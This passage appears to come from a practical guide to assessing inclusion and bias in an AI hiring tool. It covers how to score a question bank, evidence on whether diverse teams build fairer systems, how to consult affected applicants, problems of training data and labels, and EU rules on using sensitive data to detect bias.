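A score can depend more on which levels of evidence earn credit than on the answers themselves. Suppose the employer says yes to ten questions about data. It supports three answers with a document and two with a test result, and offers no evidence for the other five. The score is 100% if every yes counts, 50% if the assessor requires at least a document, and 20% if only test results count.

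Another option is to award one, two or three points according to the level. The employer would then receive 17 points out of 30, or 57%. However, three unsupported claims would earn as much as one test result. It is better to set a minimum level for each question in advance and give credit only to answers that reach it. A document is enough for a question about a protocol, because the protocol is itself a document, but a question about whether the application form works with a screen reader requires a test.

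Lee and colleagues drew on a review of 16 frameworks for assessing AI risk and found that the frameworks relied mainly on assessors' subjective judgement. They recommend clear instructions for evaluating replies. A written description of the minimum acceptable reply to each question would be one such instruction, though the assessor must still judge the quality of each document.

### Adding up the answers

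The 2025 preprint of the question bank has no scoring system, so an assessor who uses the bank must choose a method. Suppose all 253 questions apply to the hiring tool and the answers earn the following scores:

| Pillar | Questions | Share of all questions | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 57 | 23% | 90% |
| Data | 53 | 21% | 85% |
| Process | 92 | 36% | 90% |
| System | 23 | 9% | 30% |
| Governance | 28 | 11% | 85% |

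If every question has the same weight, the assessor multiplies each pillar's score by its number of questions and adds the results:

(57 × 0.90) + (53 × 0.85) + (92 × 0.90) + (23 × 0.30) + (28 × 0.85) ≈ 210

Dividing 210 by 253 gives 83%. Weighting the five pillars equally gives 76%. The lowest pillar, system, is at 30%. The employer could truthfully publish any of these figures, and 83% would look respectable even though the tool fails most of the questions about the system.

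In a more extreme case, a tool that passed every question under the other four pillars but failed all 23 system questions would still score 230 out of 253, or 91%. Weighting the pillars equally would reduce the score only to 80%.

The system pillar has little influence because few of the guidelines behind the question bank cover it. Zowghi and da Rimini's chapter has 18 guidelines on process and five on the system, and the bank has about five questions for each. A simple count therefore gives process four times the weight of the system, though nobody has shown that process is four times as important to the people a tool affects.

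Equal weights for the pillars are just as hard to justify. A system question would then be worth 0.87 percentage points of the total and a process question 0.22, only because the process pillar has more questions. Exclusions can also distort the total. If the employer declared the whole system pillar not applicable, perhaps because a vendor had built the model, the employer's score in a simple count would rise from 83% to 88%.

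### Counting the same work twice

Some of the chapter's guidelines are almost the same. P7, on process, and S4, on the system, have identical text under slightly different headings. Both recommend that teams evaluate how well they have reduced bias, record its sources in the model's specification and assess performance before release. P6 and S3 both call for designs that reflect diverse values and cultures, and recommend the same basic steps. Other guidelines overlap more loosely. H5 and P15 both advise teams to watch for new groups of users whom a system may treat differently, and P14 and S1 both call for stakeholders to take part in a final review.

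Shams and colleagues removed duplicates when they turned the guidelines into questions, but some overlap seems to remain. The system question about recording sources of bias in the model's specification is close to questions 143 and 144, which concern documenting bias mitigation in the same specification and appear to belong to the process pillar. An employer could therefore gain or lose credit under both pillars depending on whether it has a good specification.

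Repeating one question makes little difference to the score of a long assessment. If ten of 20 answers earn credit, repeating a question that earned credit raises the score from 50% to 52%, and repeating one that did not lowers it to 48%. The effect is greater in a short pillar. If the assessor selects only four system questions and one repeats a process question, a quarter of the system score depends on work already counted in the process score.

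Because the pillars overlap, Shams and colleagues advise users not to tie questions strictly to one of them. This is sensible when choosing questions but causes a problem in scoring. In the example above, about seven of the 23 system answers earned credit, as did 83 of the 92 process answers. Suppose the employer moves seven of the credited process questions to the system pillar. The system score rises from 30% to 47% (14 of 30), while the process score falls from 90% to 89% (76 of 85). The average of the five pillars rises from 76% to 79% without further work on the tool.

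To prevent this, the assessor should merge near-identical questions and assign each remaining question to one pillar in the plan. The same document can still support several answers, as long as each question is about a different part of the work.

### A single score, a profile or minimum requirements

A single score makes it easy for a board to compare this year with last year, or one vendor with another, but the comparison is fair only if the questions, weights and exclusions stay the same. A profile that gives each pillar's score and the number of questions it is based on would at least show the hiring tool's 30%.

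Even a profile can hide a serious failure within a pillar. If the tool passed 22 of the 23 system questions, its system score would be 96%, but the question it failed might be whether anyone had checked how the tool treats group B.

Minimum requirements, which a system must meet whatever its other scores, prevent good answers from making up for a failure of this kind. For the hiring tool, they could include separate test results for the 400 applicants in group B, an application form that works with a screen reader, and a named person with the power to stop the tool. Requirements based on a specific harm are easier to defend than a minimum score of, say, 60% under every pillar, because it would be hard to explain why 60% is safe and 59% is not. There should be only a few minimum requirements, because a team faced with 50 may start treating them as another form to complete.

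Trinquetel's Inclusion Scoring Card is meant to help clients and non-technical staff understand how inclusive an AI tool is. A nominated owner coordinates the scoring. The main dimensions should stay broadly the same for every tool, while the measures within them can vary. This suits a field with many kinds of tools, but two tools could receive the same score on different measures.

Companies can publish the card with a project's results or include it in a bid for work. Trinquetel also wants staff to share responsibility for the scoring "without penalising honesty". Doing both will be difficult because clients choosing between bids may well penalise a company that admits to a low score. One remedy is for clients to ask for the evidence behind each score, so that a company that honestly reports 60% can compete with one that claims 90% without support.

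Trinquetel's proposal for audit response plans may be more useful to the employer. These plans set thresholds in advance for retraining a model, flagging it or pausing its release. The employer's plan might require it to stop using the hiring tool if the selection rate for group B fell below a stated fraction of the rate for group A. The employer would then have to act on a bad result as well as report it.

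Zowghi and da Rimini object to scores on more basic grounds. They write that teams should treat the reduction of AI risk as "an interdisciplinary qualitative judgement" rather than a quantitative balance, and that stakeholders should consider vetoing a release if they foresee unintended consequences. The chapter takes this advice from a blog post about a NIST workshop and offers little argument for it, but the hiring example gives a reason for it. In the 83% score, successes on process make up for 16 failures on the system, which does nothing for rejected applicants.

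The objection still allows measurement. Under the same guideline, an organisation's policies should specify how to measure the risk of bias and by what standards. Under another, teams should give most resources to the risks most likely to cause real harm. Both fit with a profile and minimum requirements, as long as nobody treats a high score in one area as making up for harm in another.

A veto can also cover harms that nobody thought of when writing the requirements, because its holders decide whether to use it after seeing the evidence. The plan should name these holders. For the hiring tool, at least one should come from outside the employer, such as a representative of a disability organisation, since the employer's staff may be under pressure to approve the release. If the board still insists on a single number, the lowest pillar score is the safest choice, because better results under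 the other pillars cannot raise it.

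## Assessing who builds the system and who is consulted

The people category of the question bank mixes questions about who is on the team, how much influence its members have, and whether affected people outside the team take part. An employer can do well on one of these and badly on another, so the assessor should score them separately.

| Subject | What to ask | Evidence to request | A weak answer |
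|---|---|---|---|
| Team make-up | Who works on the hiring tool, in which roles and at what level? | Dated, anonymous staff counts for this team | "40% of our staff are women" |
| Influence | Who chose what the tool predicts, its training records and its cut-off score? Who objected, and what happened? | Design records, minutes and a log of requested changes | "Everyone here can speak up" |
| Outside involvement | Which applicants took part, when, and what changed as a result? | Invitations, payment records and a written response to each suggestion | "We ran a workshop with the disability community" |

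### The make-up of the team

Published staff counts for a small team can identify individuals, such as the only person with a disability in a team of eight. Staff should therefore be free not to answer, and those who do should give their answers to someone outside their management. The assessor should publish only combined figures. People who decline to answer should appear as "not stated", because counting them as non-disabled would make the figures look more certain than they are.

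The assessor also needs benchmarks for the counts. Gender has the best figures, but they measure different things. In August 2026, LinkedIn published research on who gets AI jobs, and Carrier Management (2026) and Fortune (2026) reported it in more detail. WomenTech Network, which compiles statistics on women in technology, lists several older figures alongside the LinkedIn research.

| Women's share | What the figure counts | Source |
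|---|---|---|
| 26% | People hired into AI jobs in the United States in 2025 | LinkedIn |
| 34.3% | AI professionals in the United States with LinkedIn profiles, 2025 | WomenTech Network |
| 30.5% | AI professionals worldwide with LinkedIn profiles, 2024 | WomenTech Network |
| 27% | People in AI roles at AI companies | Carrier Management |
| 31% | People in AI roles at other companies | Carrier Management |
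| 18% | "Members of technical staff", a common title for engineers and researchers at AI companies | Fortune |
| 13% | Top executives in AI leadership roles at AI companies in 27 countries | LinkedIn |

An employer whose AI staff are 30% women is above the American hiring figure but below the American workforce figure, so the result depends on which figure is used. The assessor should choose the comparison in the plan, before seeing the employer's numbers.

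According to the World Economic Forum's *Gender Parity in the Intelligent Age* (2025), the gender gap in AI talent on LinkedIn narrowed in 74 of 75 economies between 2018 and 2025. The low share of women among recent American AI hires doesn't necessarily contradict this, because the LinkedIn data covers people with AI skills rather than people starting AI jobs.

Vargas-Solar (2025) notes in *Bridging the Divide* that data on the global AI workforce rarely give a breakdown by race, disability or geography. The chapter puts women at about 15% of AI specialists in France and 20% of AI professionals in Germany, but these figures come from different and older counts than the American 34%, so they are a poor basis for ranking the countries. For ethnicity and disability, the employer would do better to compare its team with its job applicants.

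Public commitments are weak evidence of a team's make-up, and some have not lasted. Meta told staff in January 2025 it was ending its main diversity programmes, and Google told staff the following month it would stop setting hiring targets for under-represented groups. Both announcements came as the US government was turning against such programmes. An assessor who receives a diversity policy should check its date, ask whether it still applies, and request staff counts in either case.

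### Do diverse teams build less biased systems?

Many people who write about AI ethics believe that the makeup of a development team affects how its system treats people. Ulnicane (2024) analysed four high-profile reports on intersectionality in AI, which blame biased tools on a largely homogeneous group of white male developers who build their own biases into systems. *Diversity and Inclusion in AI* (2025) also cites research suggesting that diverse teams are better at finding and addressing bias. If this is right, an assessor can learn something about how a hiring tool will treat applicants from the demographics of the team that built it.

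An early field experiment gives reason for doubt. In *Biased Programmers?*, Cowgill, Dell'Acqua and colleagues (2020) asked about 400 machine learning engineers to write an algorithm that predicts mathematical ability from the biographical details on a job application. Most were attending a university bootcamp, where the task was a graded assignment, and 60 were more experienced freelancers. Each algorithm scored 20,000 people whose real results on an international test the researchers already had, for a total of 8.2 million predictions. The researchers also entered candidates who were identical except for gender, to see whether the predictions changed.

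The researchers randomly assigned the engineers to four groups. The control group received training data with a realistic flaw, an unrepresentative sample of people. Another group received data without the flaw. The other two groups received the flawed data and a reminder that algorithms can be biased, and one of them also received a plain-language guide to correcting unrepresentative samples. Within each group, the researchers varied the incentives for good performance.

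| What differed | What the researchers found |
|---|---|
| Representative training data | Less bias. About a third of the benefit arose because engineers with better data worked harder and responded more to incentives |
| A reminder about bias | More accurate predictions, mainly because they varied less, with little reduction in bias |
| The reminder and a technical guide | Less bias from engineers who understood the guide. Most did not follow it, and their algorithms were worse than those of engineers who got only the reminder |
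| The engineer's gender or ethnicity | No evidence that women or members of minorities wrote less biased code |
| Averaging predictions from a man and a woman | Better predictions than averaging those of two men |

The last two results are compatible because they concern different kinds of error. Two men's algorithms tended to make mistakes about the same people, while a man's and a woman's mistakes overlapped less, so averaging cancelled more of them. Suppose the errors of two algorithms have the same variance, *v*, a measure of how widely they spread. If the correlation between the errors is *r*, the variance of the averaged error is *v*(1 + *r*)/2. With a correlation of 0.8 the average keeps 90% of the original variance, and with a correlation of 0.2 it keeps 60%. Mixing male and female engineers can therefore reduce this variance, but it doesn't remove a bias that both algorithms share.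 If both underrate women by five points, so does their average.

VentureBeat blurred this distinction with the headline *Columbia researchers find white men are the worst at reducing AI bias*, but the article contradicts it, reporting that individual engineers were about equally biased whatever their race or gender.

The experiment has limits too. The engineers worked alone, and the researchers combined their predictions afterwards, so nobody had a colleague who might object to a bad idea. The researchers also chose what the algorithms should predict, a decision that a more varied team might question. Only about 5% of the engineers, roughly 20 people, were Black or Latino, so the experiment could easily have missed a difference between them and the others.

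More recent studies look at how people work together, but their evidence is weaker. Magalhães, de Souza Santos and colleagues (2026), in *Team Diversity Promotes Software Fairness*, gave 27 pairs of students a list of possible features for an AI system that assesses loan applications. Eight features would promote fairness, eight would threaten it and eight were neutral. One of the harmful features would flag applicants from low-income neighbourhoods for extra scrutiny. Each pair rated every feature from one ("do not implement") to four (high priority).

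The researchers compared 13 pairs that included at least one LGBTQIA+ student with 14 pairs that did not. On the 16 features that affected fairness, the pairs with an LGBTQIA+ student made an average of 6.92 clearly fair decisions, against 6.50 for the other pairs. They rejected more harmful features (5.23 against 4.29) but gave top priority to fewer helpful ones (1.69 against 2.21). They also made slightly fewer clear errors (2.15 against 2.29), but that difference is too small to mean much. Each pair's ratings should add up to 16, yet the published averages add up to 15.92 for one set and 16.08 for the other, a discrepancy as large as the gap in errors.

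The researchers ran no statistical tests on these differences because the sample was small. They also chose sexual orientation as the basis for comparison after the task, when they saw that it divided the pairs almost evenly. The pairs they call "non-diverse" may have differed in gender, race or disability. The pairs with an LGBTQIA+ member wrote more about inclusion and the others wrote more about the project's goals, which gives some reason to think that the students reasoned differently but does not justify the claim in the study's title.

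*The Role of Team Diversity in AI Systems Development* (de Souza Santos, Baldassarre and Magalhaes, 2026) reports more positive experiences among 25 professionals on four AI projects at a software company operating in Brazil and Portugal. One project was a sign-language translator, and a participant said that having a deaf person involved "completely changed the way we worked". Another team revised its dataset to include people with vitiligo, a condition that causes patches of skin to lose colour.

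These are believable examples of people noticing a problem because a colleague had experience that bore directly on the product. They do not show that any mixed team will be fairer, and the researchers did not measure bias in the finished systems. Participants were not anonymous to the interviewers and reported no drawbacks of diversity. The researchers accept that some may have given socially desirable answers.

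*Bias Smells in AI Software Development* (de Souza Santos, Magalhães and Spinola, 2026) lists a homogeneous team among six warning signs of bias. It describes what appear to be the same four projects and 25 professionals as the earlier paper, so an assessor should not count it as independent confirmation.

*An Empirical Study on the Impact of Gender Diversity on Code Quality* (Cynthia and Roy, 2025) examined 195 open-source AI projects, 39 of which had at least one woman contributor. Those 39 projects tended to have better code and to be more popular. However, good code can still produce biased predictions. It is also unclear which caused which, because a popular project attracts more contributors and so is more likely to include a woman.

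A convincing test would randomly assign people to diverse or homogeneous teams, let each team choose its own data and goals, and measure how the finished systems treat different groups. None of these studies did that. There is fair evidence that people sometimes notice problems their colleagues miss, but no good evidence that a diverse team reliably produces a less biased system. The evidence that better training data reduces bias is stronger. An employer may have other good reasons to hire a diverse team, but the assessor should not treat the team's diversity as evidence of how the system behaves.

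### Influence within the team

A colleague who notices a problem can help only if someone acts on it. The reports that Ulnicane analysed similarly call for attention to culture, power and opportunities for influence as well as numbers.

The best evidence of influence is a record of disagreement. Suppose the blind member of the hiring team reported in March that the application form did not work with a screen reader, and a manager closed the report in April without fixing the form. The assessor learns more from that entry than from the team's headcount. A log with no objections is also suspicious, because staff may have learned that objecting is pointless. Zowghi and da Rimini recommend safe, anonymous ways for employees to raise concerns, and the assessor can ask how many concerns employees have raised this way and what happened to them.

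In *Accessibility People, You Go Work on That Thing of Yours over There*, Moharana, Bennett and colleagues (2025) show how influence can depend on one person's persistence. They interviewed 25 people who worked on AI at a large technology company, including data scientists, product managers and safety analysts, seven of whom identified as disabled. One manager saw that the requirements for a new product did not mention accessibility, so she added it, found engineers and testers, and spent six months reminding colleagues before the company created a formal role. An expert on a related project had seemed able to help until the company reorganised and laid off staff.

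Several people also described unpaid extra work, such as testing models from the perspective of their own identity group. *Organization Matters* (2025) cites research finding that responsible-AI work often falls to marginalised staff, who do it as volunteers, and that it rarely advances their careers. An assessor should therefore ask whether inclusion work appears in someone's job description, whether it counts in performance reviews, and who would take it over if that person left. If nobody would, the work depends on one employee's commitment and the employer has no reliable process for it.

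Existing reviews can also leave out a whole group. A safety analyst told Moharana and colleagues that the company's tests covered gender, race and religion but never disability. The company had separate guidelines for accessibility and responsible AI, and staff often could not tell which applied. For instance, it was unclear who should fix a model that produced an offensive picture of a disabled person. For the hiring tool, the assessor could pick a realistic fault and ask two managers separately who is responsible for fixing it.

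The interviews are limited as evidence because the researchers worked at the company themselves, recruited partly through accessibility discussion groups and usually heard from only one member of a team. The study is a good guide to what can go wrong, but not to how common these failures are.

### Why staff cannot stand in for applicants

Zowghi and da Rimini warn in guideline H3 of their chapter that teams should not expect diverse members to stand in for affected communities, whose members hold a range of views. The blind engineer may understand screen readers well, but also has a job, technical training and colleagues to ask for help. A blind applicant may use different software or have given up on the form after 20 minutes. The engineer also has no special knowledge of what deaf applicants need.

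The chapter's guideline H8 seems to conflict with this, since it recommends that data science teams be as diverse as the populations their systems will affect. A team of eight cannot match 2,000 applicants on age, ethnicity, disability and a dozen other attributes. The employer can reasonably use H8 to guide hiring, but still has to consult people outside the team, for the reasons given in H3.

### Consulting people outside the team

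The assessor can begin with how the employer found the people it consulted. At the company that Moharana and colleagues studied, one team aimed for about 10% of research participants to have a disability. In a study with 20 participants, that meant two people to represent every kind of disability. If a fault in the hiring tool's form affected a quarter of disabled applicants, a test with two disabled applicants chosen at random would miss it 56% of the time, compared with 6% for a test with ten.

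Broad categories can also miss the people who need to be consulted. Staff at the company wanted to consult people with limb differences because an image generator was portraying them badly, but the standard recruitment form had only three questions on disability and could not identify them. The employer should therefore choose participants according to the faults it suspects. To check the online form, it needs people who use screen readers, voice control or keyboard-only navigation. To check the scoring, it needs people with career gaps or foreign qualifications. It should also include applicants the tool rejected and people who abandoned the form. A disability organisation or migrant group could recruit the participants, so that nobody has to criticise an employer while hoping for a job there.

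Payment should cover people's time, travel and any support they need, such as an interpreter. As a rough benchmark, Moharana and colleagues gave the company's own staff the equivalent of $60 for an hour's interview. Applicants who explain how a tool failed them do work at least as valuable to the employer. Some consultation is also emotionally taxing. *Dark and Bright Side of Participatory Red-Teaming with Targets of Stereotyping* (2026) cites earlier research in which members of a stereotyped group rated the same AI conversations as more harmful than outsiders did, and describes the psychological effects of such testing as still underexplored.

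The money has to be in the original budget. One research manager at the company said that the question of who would pay for the research, staff and data always came up in accessibility projects, and argued that teams should plan for these costs from the start. Without a budget line, the employer will probably consult whoever is available and willing to take part unpaid.

How much people can change depends on when they are consulted. Another team at the company wanted to study how employees who use assistive technology experienced internal IT support. The approval process, meant to protect participants, took so long that the team moved on to other priorities and never ran the study. An employer can avoid this by seeking approval before it needs the participants. It can also hold the first session before anyone has decided what the tool will predict. A session in the week before release can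 improve the wording of the form, but it is unlikely to change the training data.

People also need to know which decisions are open to them. Zowghi and da Rimini want affected communities to help answer why a project should happen at all. They also want stakeholders involved in the sign-off at the final review, "particularly if their input propelled significant changes". This condition is a weakness because it gives the strongest claim to a final say to people whose advice the team accepted, although those whose advice it rejected have more reason to want one.

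Consultation sometimes exposes conflicts. A team at one company planned to let blind people ask an AI model about images, but the company's safety filter would block questions and answers about sexual content. A safety analyst argued that blind people should be able to get descriptions of anything sighted people can see. More consultation alone would not settle this, because the filter also exists for a reason. Someone has to make the decision, and the people affected should know who made it and be able to read the reasons.

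### Recognising token consultation

Consultation is token when an organisation collects opinions that have no real chance of affecting a decision. Neither attendance figures nor the share of suggestions adopted can show this. Suppose an employer accepts ten of the 12 suggestions applicants make about the hiring tool. The ten might concern colours and wording, while the two it rejected were to lower the cut-off score and let a recruiter review every low-scoring application. An assessor should ask which suggestion would have required the biggest change from the employer and what happened to it.

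An employer can reject advice in good faith, since applicants may disagree with one another and some suggestions may be illegal or make the tool worse for another group. Assessors can judge a rejection by whether the employer gave a reason that someone could challenge. A good record lists each suggestion, who decided on it, the reason and any change to the tool, because an assessor can't check a general statement such as "We listened carefully to all feedback."

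A researcher at the company worried about overburdening small groups of disabled people with requests to take part in studies. The employer can reduce this burden by reading existing research first and sharing what it learns between projects, but it should still consult disabled people.

A lack of complaints after release is weak evidence that users are satisfied. A data scientist at the company pointed out that people with speech disabilities might be unable to use a voice product or to report the problem through it. The hiring tool needs a way to complain other than the online form, such as a phone number and a postal address. Zowghi and da Rimini suggest appointing a community engagement manager who stays in contact with affected people for a fixed period after release, which would also give applicants a named person to call.

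The employer should also tell participants what it did with their advice. To check this, the assessor can send the employer's record of the consultation to a few participants and ask whether it is accurate. If they first learn from it what happened to their suggestions, the employer never reported back.

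## Assessing the data

An employer with a diverse team and a good record of consultation can still train its hiring tool on poor data. In the experiment by Cowgill and colleagues, poor data led to more biased predictions.

Buscemi, Deckenbrunnen and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing High-Risk AI Systems under the EU AI Act*, distinguish controls, such as policies and documentation, from tests, which measure something directly. An assessor of data needs both:

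| Check | Document to request | Test to run |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Dated statement of why the employer collected the records | Compare it with what the tool now does |
| People | Counts by group for past and current applicants | Recount from the records |
| Labels | Written definition of each label, including "hired" | Have two people relabel a sample |
| Labellers | Coded list of who made which decisions | Compare their decisions on similar applications |
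| Consent | The notice applicants saw and a log of opt-outs | Look for ten people who opted out in the training file |
| New use | Comparison of the old and new jobs and forms | Look for fields whose meaning has changed |

### Why the employer collected the data

In guideline D1, Zowghi and da Rimini advise teams to establish, before the design stage, why and how data about people will be collected and who will collect it. The hiring tool learned from 10,000 past applications that the employer had kept to fill vacancies and that nobody had chosen as good examples of hiring.

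A useful purpose statement is specific enough to rule out some uses. Hutiri and Hoag (2025), in *Fair Human-Centric Image Benchmark (FHIBE) Datasheet*, write that Sony AI created its collection of photographs to evaluate fairness and robustness in computer vision. A team that wanted to train a model on the photographs would know that this was a different use. It also matters when the statement was written, because an employer that writes it after building the tool can make it fit the tool.

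### Who is in the data

Group B makes up 8% of past applications (800 of 10,000) but 20% of current applicants (400 of 2,000). To raise its share of the past applications to 20%, the employer would need to add 1,500 group B records, for 2,300 out of 11,500. Adding 1,200 would bring group B to 2,000 records, which is 20% of the original 10,000 but only about 18% of the new total of 11,200.

Current applicants are an imperfect benchmark because they don't include people who gave up on the online form. Similarly, Alderman, Palmer and colleagues (2024) point out in *Tackling algorithmic bias and promoting transparency in health datasets* that people who struggle to get health care are missing from hospital and clinic records. They also warn that a category such as "other" can hide small groups. The assessor should therefore ask for counts within group B by sex, age and type of job, since all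 1,500 new records could come from young men applying to one warehouse.

### Why more records may not remove bias

Suppose the employer used to hire 10% of applicants from group A and 5% from group B, and the new records follow the same pattern:

| Records | Group A | Hired | Group B | Hired |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 9,200 | 920 (10%) | 800 | 40 (5%) |
| Added | 0 | 0 | 1,500 | 75 (5%) |
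| Combined | 9,200 | 920 (10%) | 2,300 | 115 (5%) |

Group B now has the right share of the records, but its hiring rate is the same as before. The extra records do help the model learn about the group, which it can't do well from a few examples. The 95% margin of error around the 5% rate is about 1.5 percentage points with 800 records and about 0.9 with 2,300. But if the old rate resulted from discrimination, the model only learns that discriminatory rate more precisely.

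Synthetic datasets can have the same fault. Shams and colleagues include a question on these datasets, which protect privacy while keeping the statistical properties of the real data. They would therefore also keep the gap between 10% and 5%.

Alderman and colleagues describe a well-known case of bias caused by the label. Developers trained an algorithm to allocate health-care resources, using patients' past costs as a stand-in for their need for care. Black patients had historically received too few resources, so the algorithm underestimated how ill they were. Once researchers found the cause, developers could reduce the bias by reformulating the algorithm. Adding more Black patients with the same kind of cost records would not have corrected the label.

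The hiring tool uses "hired" as a stand-in for "able to do the job". The employer could train the tool on later job performance instead, but it has performance records only for people it hired, and only 40 of those in the original data were from group B. Managers' ratings may also be biased.

The groups may have applied for different jobs or had different qualifications, so the gap in hiring rates does not prove discrimination. The assessor could remove names and other signs of group membership from 200 old applications and ask recruiters who did not make the original decisions to decide on them again. If the gap shrinks, the labels taken from the original decisions are suspect. Checking the tool's accuracy against those labels would not reveal the problem, since a tool that repeated every past decision would be 100% accurate.

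### How the records describe people, and who labelled them

The records also label people's attributes. In guideline P4, Zowghi and da Rimini advise teams to consider what purpose a category like gender serves and whether its definition excludes anyone, such as non-binary people. There is little legitimate reason for the hiring tool to use gender when it scores an application, but the employer needs it to check the scores afterwards. The assessor should therefore ask which steps use each field, as well as whether the field exists.

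For facial analysis, guideline D8 recommends replacing gender labels with visible features such as a beard or makeup. This makes sense if a system only needs to describe appearance. The guideline also suggests using material such as Instagram captions to understand users' identity more precisely. That is poor advice for an employer, because it would mean gathering personal information that applicants never offered.

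Large datasets have often relied on guesses about the people in them. *Algorithmic Fairness Datasets* (2022) describes IBM's Diversity in Faces, a 2019 collection of about a million photographs from Flickr. Software did most of the labelling, and both software and human workers inferred people's age and gender. A dataset like this can contain a wide range of faces without recording how the people would describe themselves.

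The recruiters who made the past decisions supplied the "hired" labels. If one recruiter made 60% of those decisions, the tool mostly learned that person's judgement. Random mistakes make the labels less reliable for everyone, but a recruiter who consistently underrated group B would teach the tool to do the same. The employer can help the assessor tell random mistakes from consistent bias by attaching an anonymous recruiter code to every decision.

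### Consent and opting out

Past job applicants probably did not expect their applications to be used to train software. Guideline D3 recommends offering people choices about how an organisation collects, stores and uses their data, including a way to opt out of both training and use of the model where possible. The assessor should read the notice that applicants saw and check whether refusing could have harmed their application. The assessor should also check whether applicants could opt out before training, because deleting a record afterwards does not remove what the model learned from it.

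Opt-outs can also change who is in the data. If 30% of group B and 10% of group A withdrew from the enlarged dataset, group B's share would fall from 20% to 16%. The employer should respect those choices and find out why group B trusts it less.

An image can be publicly available without the people in it having consented to its use. *Fair human-centric image dataset for ethical AI benchmarking* (Xiang, Andrews and colleagues, 2025) reviews 27 image datasets that researchers had used to evaluate fairness. Most came from the internet, only four mentioned consent, and their creators had withdrawn seven. According to the paper, many dataset developers wrongly assume that a Creative Commons licence, which permits reuse of a picture, also deals with the privacy of the people in it.

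### Whether the data suit the new use

Zowghi and da Rimini recommend asking who decides whether a dataset is suitable, and analysing whether it is compatible with each new purpose a team reuses it for. For instance, an employer's old form may have asked for "years of experience" while the new one asks for "years of paid experience". A carer who had done voluntary work would then look less experienced than an identical applicant who filled in the old form. CSIRO numbers some of these guidelines differently on its website, so citing them by title is safer.

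A diverse dataset can still mislead if it differs from the conditions in which people will use the system. Xiang and colleagues found that software for detecting people in photographs was more accurate for darker skin tones on their own dataset, but more accurate for lighter skin tones on another, FACET. This was partly because of how much of each body was visible. In pictures that showed most of the body, one detection model had no significant difference in accuracy by skin tone. An employer that reports testing on "a diverse dataset" should also explain how the data resemble its applicants.

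### The conflict between privacy and measurement

Guideline P18 recommends collecting demographic data, including age and gender identity, to monitor a system for bias. But guideline D3 gives people choices about their data, and D2 notes that some will be uncomfortable disclosing attributes such as sexuality or religion. Anonymisation can make this conflict worse, because if the employer deletes everything that could reveal who belongs to group B, nobody can measure how the tool treats that group.

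One compromise is pseudonymisation, which replaces names with codes. The employer can keep each person's group in a separate file that recruiters and the scoring tool cannot open, and let a few authorised analysts link it to the scores. The employer still has to get the information, which it can do in four main ways.

Self-report is usually the best method, because people know their own background and can see what they are disclosing. But people who answer may differ from those who don't. Suppose the tool shortlists 320 of the 1,600 applicants in group A (20%) and 40 of the 400 in group B (10%). Everyone in group A states their group, but only 200 people in group B do, including 30 of the 40 on the shortlist. The measured rate for group B is then 15%, which makes the tool look much fairer than it is. The assessor should always also ask for the results for the "not stated" group.

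A trusted third party can hold the sensitive data, match it to the tool's scores by code and give the employer only group totals. Applicants may be more willing to answer if the employer never sees their individual replies. However, this adds another organisation that could lose or misuse the data, and some laws restrict such arrangements.

Employers can also infer attributes, for example from names, but errors tend to hide differences between groups. Suppose software correctly identifies 80% of group B and wrongly places 10% of group A in it. The inferred group has 480 people, a third of whom belong to group A. If the errors are unrelated to who reaches the shortlist, the measured rates are 13% for the inferred group and 19% for everyone else, so the real gap of ten percentage points appears to be about six. Xiang and colleagues add that guesses about race and gender can entrench stereotypes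 and cause psychological harm when they are wrong.

A separate test set consists of applications that volunteers write solely for testing. The volunteers state their attributes, so real applicants don't have to disclose theirs. But volunteers may write better applications than the people who struggle most with the form, so the test can miss faults.

| Method | Main advantage | Main weakness | Best use |
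|---|---|---|---|
| Self-report | People describe themselves | Those who decline may differ | Regular monitoring |
| Trusted third party | The employer sees only totals | Legal limits on sharing | When applicants distrust the employer |
| Inferred attributes | Needs no answers from applicants | Errors hide gaps and can cause harm | A rough check for large gaps, if lawful |
| Separate test set | Clear consent | Volunteers may not be typical | Testing before release |

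An employer could test a tool on data from volunteers before release and collect voluntarily self-reported attributes afterwards. Inferred attributes should not be the only evidence that a tool is fair.

### EU rules on using sensitive data

Article 10(5) of the EU's AI Act allowed developers of high-risk systems to use sensitive data to detect and correct bias. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) replaced it with Article 4a, which keeps that permission and extends it to organisations that use high-risk systems, and to developers and users of other AI systems and models. The amendments entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to IAPP's *Rewriting the rules of AI*.

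The permission covers what EU data protection law calls special categories of personal data. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 4a* lists these as race or ethnicity, health, sex life, sexual orientation, religious or philosophical beliefs, political opinions, union membership, genetic data, and biometric data used to identify someone. Sex and age are not on the list, so the employer can compare results for men and women, or for older and younger applicants, under ordinary data protection rules. It would need Article 4a or another legal basis to compare results by ethnicity, and probably by disability, which will often involve health data.

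An organisation may use these data only exceptionally, where this is strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. It must also meet six conditions:

1. Other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not do the job effectively.
2. The organisation limits reuse and applies up-to-date security and privacy measures, including pseudonymisation.
3. Only authorised people have access, under confidentiality obligations, and the organisation documents that access.
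4. No other party receives the data or has access to them.
5. The organisation deletes the data once it has corrected the bias or the retention period ends, whichever comes first.
6. Its records explain why it needed the data and why other data would not do.

The fourth condition makes it harder to use a trusted third party or an outside assessor. An employer that relies on Article 4a cannot simply send an auditor its file of applicants' ethnic origins. It is unclear from the article whether a contractor acting on the employer's instructions counts as another party, or what happens if applicants give their details directly to an independent body, so the employer needs legal advice on both questions. The assessor can avoid the problem by checking only the calculation method and group totals while the employer's own analyst runs the test. The test and the check must take place before the employer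 deletes the data under the fifth condition.

Lawmakers considered a looser rule, but according to Mondaq's *Digital Omnibus on AI*, the final agreement reinstated the "strict necessity" standard. National Law Review reports that in January 2026 the EU's data protection authorities had recommended keeping this standard, with a clearly limited scope and strong safeguards.

The permission already applies, but many of the duties it supports do not yet. The rules for the high-risk category that includes recruitment apply from 2 December 2027. They will cover a private employer's tool already in use by then only if its design later changes significantly. Article 4a also does not require anyone to look for bias in systems outside the high-risk category. Discrimination law applies in either case, so the later date is not a reason for an employer to postpone testing.

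A separate proposal to change EU data protection law is still under discussion, so an assessor should not yet accept it as a legal basis for training a tool. Kitson (2026) reports in *Compliance experts warn EU AI proposal could weaken data privacy* that it would let organisations develop and operate AI using personal data without first obtaining consent. In a survey of 114 senior compliance professionals in Irish financial services, 64% opposed it. Member states agreed their negotiating position in October 2026, according to netzpolitik.org's *Digitaler Omnibus*.

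### A standard for health data

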